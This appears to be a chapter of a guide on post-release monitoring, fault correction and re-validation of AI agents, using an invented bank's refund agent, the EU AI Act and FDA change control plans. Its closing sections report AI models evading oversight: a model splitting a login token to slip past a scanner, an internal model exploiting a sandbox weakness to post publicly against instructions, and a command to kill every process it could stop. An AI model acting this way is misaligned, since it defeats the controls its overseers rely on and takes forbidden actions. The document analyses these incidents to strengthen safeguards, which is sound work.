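The hardest objection to answer is that automated monitors can share the faults of the systems they check. A complaint that misleads the agent may also mislead a monitoring model that reads the same text, and a supplier's update can change both the agent and the monitor at once. Suppose a model judge checks 2,000 letters a week. It finds 60% of the bad letters when 2% are bad, and after an update it finds 30% when 4% are bad. It flags 24 bad letters a week both before and after the update, so the chart shows no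 change even though the number of bad letters has doubled.

A judge from another supplier, exact checks and planted errors all reduce this risk. But the bank still needs people to grade a random sample that no model has selected. It also needs an occasional audit, because monitors track only what somebody chose to measure. An auditor can ask why the bank doesn't measure wrongly refused refunds, or who raised the warning level from 15 to 20 in March.

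### What the EU AI Act requires

In the European Union, providers of *high-risk* AI systems have a legal duty to monitor them after release. According to Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, high-risk systems include those that evaluate people's creditworthiness. A *provider* develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it into service under its own name. A bank that built its own AI credit scorecard would therefore be a provider.

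The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 72*, requires providers to:

- set up and document a monitoring system in proportion to the technology and its risks
- actively and systematically collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's lifetime
- use the data to evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems
- analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, where that is relevant
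- base all this on a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation

The purpose of such monitoring, according to the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, is to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. A provider that only files its data for a yearly report would not fulfill that purpose. Article 72 sets no sample sizes or thresholds. Financial institutions whose internal governance is already subject to EU rules may include the monitoring of credit and certain insurance systems in their existing arrangements, provided that it gives equivalent protection.

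The original Act required the Commission to issue a binding template for the plan by February 2026. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template. The change is meant to give providers more freedom to fit the monitoring to their organisation.

The Omnibus also postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, which were due on 2 August 2026:

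| Kind of high-risk system | New start date |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as credit scoring (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

Providers of credit-scoring systems may thus have only three months between the guidance and the start date.

The start date of the monitoring duty is less clear. The postponement names only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 72 is in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore treats the duty as in force since 2 August 2026 for systems in some regulated products. That reading is possible, but it leaves the duty with little content for now, because providers would be monitoring compliance with requirements that do not yet apply.

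The invented bank's two systems probably fall outside the duty, because handling complaints about fees is not assessing credit. If the bank also offered an AI credit scorecard to customers in the EU, its release date would matter. A system already in use before the new start date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030 regardless. If the scorecard was in use before the start date, the bank would have to decide whether a new model version is a significant change in design.

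## Correcting faults and validating again

Half a week after the payment team moves its tool to a new server, validators run 100 new complaints through the refund agent in the simulated bank. In four of them, the agent refunds the same fee twice. It has already handled 1,000 live complaints on the new server, so it has probably paid some real customers twice as well.

### Containing the damage

The bank first suspends the agent's payment login. The agent can still propose refunds, but staff check and pay them. With only four failures, the estimate of the fault rate is imprecise, and its 95% interval runs from about 1% to 10%. Suspension is still right, because even at 1% the agent would issue about 20 duplicate refunds a week.

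The bank then identifies the affected customers from the payment system, which records every refund, so it doesn't have to estimate their number. It finds 40 customers who each received an extra £35, or £1,400 in total.

Reversing those payments can cause new harm. If the bank takes back £35 without warning, a customer who has spent it may go overdrawn and owe another fee. The bank could write to the customers first, or let them keep the money. It should track this work separately from the fix to the agent.

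### Finding the cause

In three of the four failed runs, the log contains the same sequence:

1. In step 6, the agent orders a refund of £35.
2. The payment system pays, but its reply takes too long, so the tool returns a time-out error.
3. The agent treats the error as a failed payment and sends the order again.
4. In step 7, the agent finds a £35 refund on the account and overlooks the second one.

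The fourth run has a different cause. A branch had already refunded the fee by hand and recorded it as a "goodwill credit", which the agent did not recognise as a refund. The new server did not cause this error, so it is probably a rarer fault that the tests before release missed. If the bank corrected only the handling of time-outs, some double refunds would continue.

An explanation can fit the log and still be wrong, so testers should try to make the fault appear and disappear. Suppose the simulated payment system timed out in 5 of the 100 runs, about as often as the real one, and the agent paid twice in 3 of those 5. The testers replay those three runs without the time-out, then add a time-out to runs that went well. They replay each run several times because the agent may act differently every time. If the agent pays twice in about 60% of replays with a time-out and never without one,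 the testers have found the cause.

### Choosing a change

Most of the corrections that Grant Thornton suggests change the prompt or the agent's settings. The bank can often add a safeguard in ordinary software:

| Finding | Grant Thornton's correction | Safeguard outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | Refine the prompt | Compare every sum and date with the policy |
| Bad retrieval | Change how the software splits and scores documents | Remove expired policies from the store |
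| Unsafe tool use | Narrow the tool permissions; add a fallback path | Reject a second refund of the same fee |
| Exceeded limits | Reduce the autonomy or the number of steps | Apply the £200 cap to the total paid on a complaint |
| Poor drafts | Improve the examples and the description of the reader | Insert standard text on how to appeal |
| Repeated overrides by staff | Update the prompt, guardrails or autonomy limits | Send that kind of complaint straight to staff |

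For the double refunds, the bank could add a sentence to the prompt telling the agent to check the account after any error. Or it could change the payment system to record each refund against the fee's transaction number and reject a second one. If staff also enter that number when they refund a fee by hand, the rule covers the goodwill credit too.

| | Prompt change | Rule in the payment system |
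|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed | Hundreds of runs, because the model may ignore the instruction occasionally | A few exact tests, because the same order gets the same answer every time |
| After a new model version | Test again | Still valid if the payment system is unchanged |
| Against a prompt injection | An attacker may override it | Unaffected by what the model reads |
| Main weakness | No guarantee in any single run | Covers only what someone can define exactly |

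A tester can verify the rule without the agent. She sends two orders for the same fee directly to the payment system, then tries a different sum, a fee that staff have already refunded, and two orders at the same moment. Burugupalli and colleagues likewise recommend security controls that work whether or not the model follows its instructions.

The rule can still miss some cases. A customer who is charged twice has two fees, each with its own transaction number. If the payment system rejects a second refund of the first fee, the agent might refund the other one. The bank therefore has to treat both fees as one claim, and test the rule both with and without the agent running.

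A control outside the model is also weaker if it only searches for suspicious text. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected a login token in its first attempt and blocked it. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner didn't detect it. Withdrawing the token's access to those solutions would have been safer because it wouldn't have relied on detecting the token.

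The bank should make both changes. The payment rule prevents the loss, and the prompt change reduces the number of second orders. Without the prompt change, the agent might take a rejected order as proof that the refund failed and tell the customer so.

### When to close the finding

Grant Thornton's closure rule leaves the threshold for recurrence and the number of test runs to the bank. It also calls for an audit trail that links the finding, the correction and the result.

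For the prompt change, testers count the runs in which the agent sends a second order, whether or not the payment system blocks it. If the fault rate were still 4%, the chance of 74 clean runs in a row would be:

0.96⁷⁴ ≈ 0.049

So 74 clean runs are reasonable evidence that the rate has fallen below 4%. They are poor evidence that the fault has gone:

| True fault rate after the change | Chance of 74 clean runs | Chance of 300 clean runs |
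|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4.9% | Almost zero |
| 2% | 22% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 48% | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | 93% | 74% |

A change that only halved the fault rate would pass the 74-run test more than one time in five. The bank accepts wrong decisions in at most 1% of the refund agent's cases, so it needs about 300 runs without a wrong decision on different complaints, as in the original tests.

Testers can learn more from fewer runs if they know what triggers the fault. Here, they can make the simulated payment system time out every time. If the agent then handles 29 complaints without sending a second order, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of time-outs lead to one (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). If 5% of live runs have time-outs, then time-outs would cause second orders in fewer than 0.5% of all runs. This limit is tighter than the one from 300 ordinary runs and takes about a tenth as many runs. But it assumes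 that time-outs stay at 5%, and the test can't detect other causes, such as the goodwill credit, so the bank should do both kinds of test.

Developers may need several attempts to correct the prompt. On each attempt, a fault that still occurs in 4% of runs has about a 5% chance of passing the 74-run test by luck. Over five attempts, the chance that it passes at least once is 22%. The bank should record every attempt, including the failures. If it expects up to five attempts, it can require 113 clean runs each time, which keeps the overall chance of a lucky pass below 5%.

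After the tests, the bank restores payments in stages. It could start with refunds of up to £35 and set an alert for any second order that the payment system rejects. If 1,000 live complaints produce no alert, the rule of three puts the fault rate below about 0.3%.

### What a correction can break

A *regression* is a failure in something that worked before a change. *Regression tests* check for such failures by repeating tests the system has already passed.

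Regressions can be large. In tests by Li and colleagues, Progent, a defence against prompt injection, blocked so many useful tools that the agent could complete few of its ordinary tasks. Progent would have looked effective to anyone who measured only successful attacks. The monitor that OpenAI built after its incidents also interrupted users unnecessarily. OpenAI has kept adjusting the monitor but gives no figures.

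New model versions can also behave worse. In AISI's scope test, the newer the OpenAI model, the more often it completed a supply-chain attack. A company that upgraded without repeating such a test could have missed the increase, even if the newer model did its ordinary work better.

The refund agent's new prompt tells it to check the account after any error, which could make it too cautious. It might query the account repeatedly, reach its step limit and hand a simple complaint to staff. Testers should therefore repeat the ordinary complaints as well as the failed ones, and compare refusals, hand-overs and steps per run with those of the old version.

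Some differences between versions will be due to chance. Suppose 15 of 300 complaints have different results under the new prompt. Testers can run each of those complaints ten more times on both versions. If the old version gets a complaint right ten times out of ten and the new version only twice, the new prompt has almost certainly caused a regression.

A correction can also fit the old cases too closely. All the failed payments in the test returned a time-out, so a developer might write a prompt only about time-outs. The agent could then pass every old case and still pay twice when the connection drops or the reply arrives garbled. The validators should write new cases with different errors and hide them from the developers. Once the developers have seen those cases, the validators can add them to the regression tests, but the next correction will need new ones.

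### How much to repeat after a change

The payment team's move to a new server did not alter the model or the prompt, yet it exposed a fault in the agent. In its worked cases, VITAL calls for re-validation after material changes to data sources, models, prompts, tools, permissions or intended use, among other things. The bank could turn such a list into minimum tests:

| Change | Repeat at least | Can usually keep |
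|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Failed cases, new cases of the same kind, 300 ordinary complaints, adversarial prompts | Exact tests of caps and permissions |
| Document set | Document checks, retrieval tests, complaints that the changed documents decide, a sample of others | Tests of tools and permissions |
| Tool | Every test that uses the tool, including errors and limits; complete runs from start to finish | Tests of tone and clarity |
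| Model version | All core and agent tests; the error rates of any model judge | Exact tests of other software |
| Autonomy level | Context of use and risk score first, then all tests, including human review and the stop button | Only exact tests of unchanged limits |

These amounts are a matter of judgement. Published research offers limited help, because how long evidence stays valid was the least-studied subject in the survey by Mirto and colleagues. The document row assumes that only the content changes. If the bank changes how its software searches the documents, the search could return different passages for any complaint, so the bank should repeat all 300.

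Burugupalli and colleagues say that evidence from other kinds of evaluation can be reused if the tested system and the one in use are similar enough in configuration, data, tool permissions, workflow limits and acceptance criteria. The bank can apply the same condition to its own old results. If it changes the prompt, its test of the £200 cap is still valid because the cap is in the payment system. Its test of whether the agent hands over contradictory complaints no longer holds, because that behaviour depends on how the model responds to the prompt.

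Several small changes can add up to a large one. If each new prompt is allowed to be half a percentage point worse than the last, the rate of unsupported claims could rise from 2% to 5% in six updates without any update failing. The bank should therefore compare each version with both its predecessor and the originally approved version.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends this double comparison for medical devices that contain AI, as part of a *predetermined change control plan*, in which a manufacturer describes future changes before making them. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new marketing application for each one.

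The current final version of the guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), from August of that year. The FDA's December 2024 version sets out the three parts of a plan in detail:

- The *description of modifications* lists a limited number of specific changes, how often they will happen, and whether software or people will carry them out.
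- The *modification protocol* covers the data, any retraining, the tests and the update procedure. It sets acceptance criteria in advance and keeps the test data away from the developers.
- The *impact assessment* examines the benefits and risks of each change alone, how the changes affect one another, and what they do in combination.

If a change fails its criteria and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer records the failure and does not make the change. It may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

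In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software watches hospital patients for signs that their condition is becoming unstable. The manufacturer's plan allows it to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as the software still detects nearly as many real emergencies. In one scenario, the retrained model meets both criteria, and the manufacturer can release it. In another, the model can predict instability before it starts. The manufacturer wants to advertise this ability, but the plan contains no tests for it, so the manufacturer has to make a new submission.

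The bank could write a similar plan for the yearly update of its fee policy:

| Part | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Description | Replace the fee policy once a year; leave the model, tools and £200 cap unchanged |
| Protocol | Test 300 ordinary complaints and 60 new ones about the changed fees; accept no refund at an outdated rate |
| Impact assessment | The agent may apply the new policy to fees charged before it took effect |
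| If the tests fail | Staff handle complaints about the changed fees until the agent passes |

The last entry is necessary because the bank can't cancel this change. The new policy comes into force whether or not the agent is ready.

A supplier's model update is harder to plan for. The FDA's approach works best when a manufacturer retrains its own model, because the manufacturer can describe the change in advance and decide not to release it. The bank rents its language model from a supplier, which may not disclose what it has changed. If the supplier withdraws the old version, the bank cannot refuse the new one. The bank can then specify its tests and fallback in a plan, but it can't describe the change.

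The bank can reduce this problem by negotiating a long notice period and keeping a second model that has already passed its tests. Burugupalli and colleagues recommend a register of outside dependencies that includes such fallbacks. If neither model passes, staff go back to handling the complaints.

The plan also has less legal force at a bank than at a device maker. The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan may break US law, and the FDA can seek to have the product seized. The bank's plan is an internal document that a manager under pressure could rewrite, so an independent validator should approve it before the first change, along with any later amendments.

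### How OpenAI paused and restored a model

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI published an account of how it paused and then partially restored use of an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had recently disproved a conjecture in geometry. During limited use inside the company, it did things that tests before deployment had not revealed.

In one incident, a model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The company had told the model to post its results only on the internal messaging service Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions, which asked for a public submission on the code-sharing site GitHub. The *sandbox*, the restricted environment the model ran in, was supposed to block this. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked, but after about an hour this one found a weakness in the sandbox and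 made the submission.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it.

After this and other incidents, including the split login token, the company paused internal access and made several changes:

- It built new tests from the incidents, with runs as long as those in real use.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, where it had tended to lose track of them.
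- It added a monitor that examines the whole trajectory and can pause a session. The user then decides whether the work should continue.
- It gave users a better view of what the model had done.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

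OpenAI did the work in a sound order and sensibly restored only limited access. The evidence that the problem was resolved is harder to judge because the account doesn't give the number of situations OpenAI replayed or the share of unwanted actions the safeguards caught. OpenAI also notes that a replayed run may not repeat the original behaviour, so some clean replays may have been due to luck.

The severity ratings are also debatable. In one case the safeguards missed, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to stop on its machine, and the command failed only because it timed out. The result was harmless, but a bank that rated faults only by their results would also have to give a low rating to a £2,000 refund that failed because the connection dropped.
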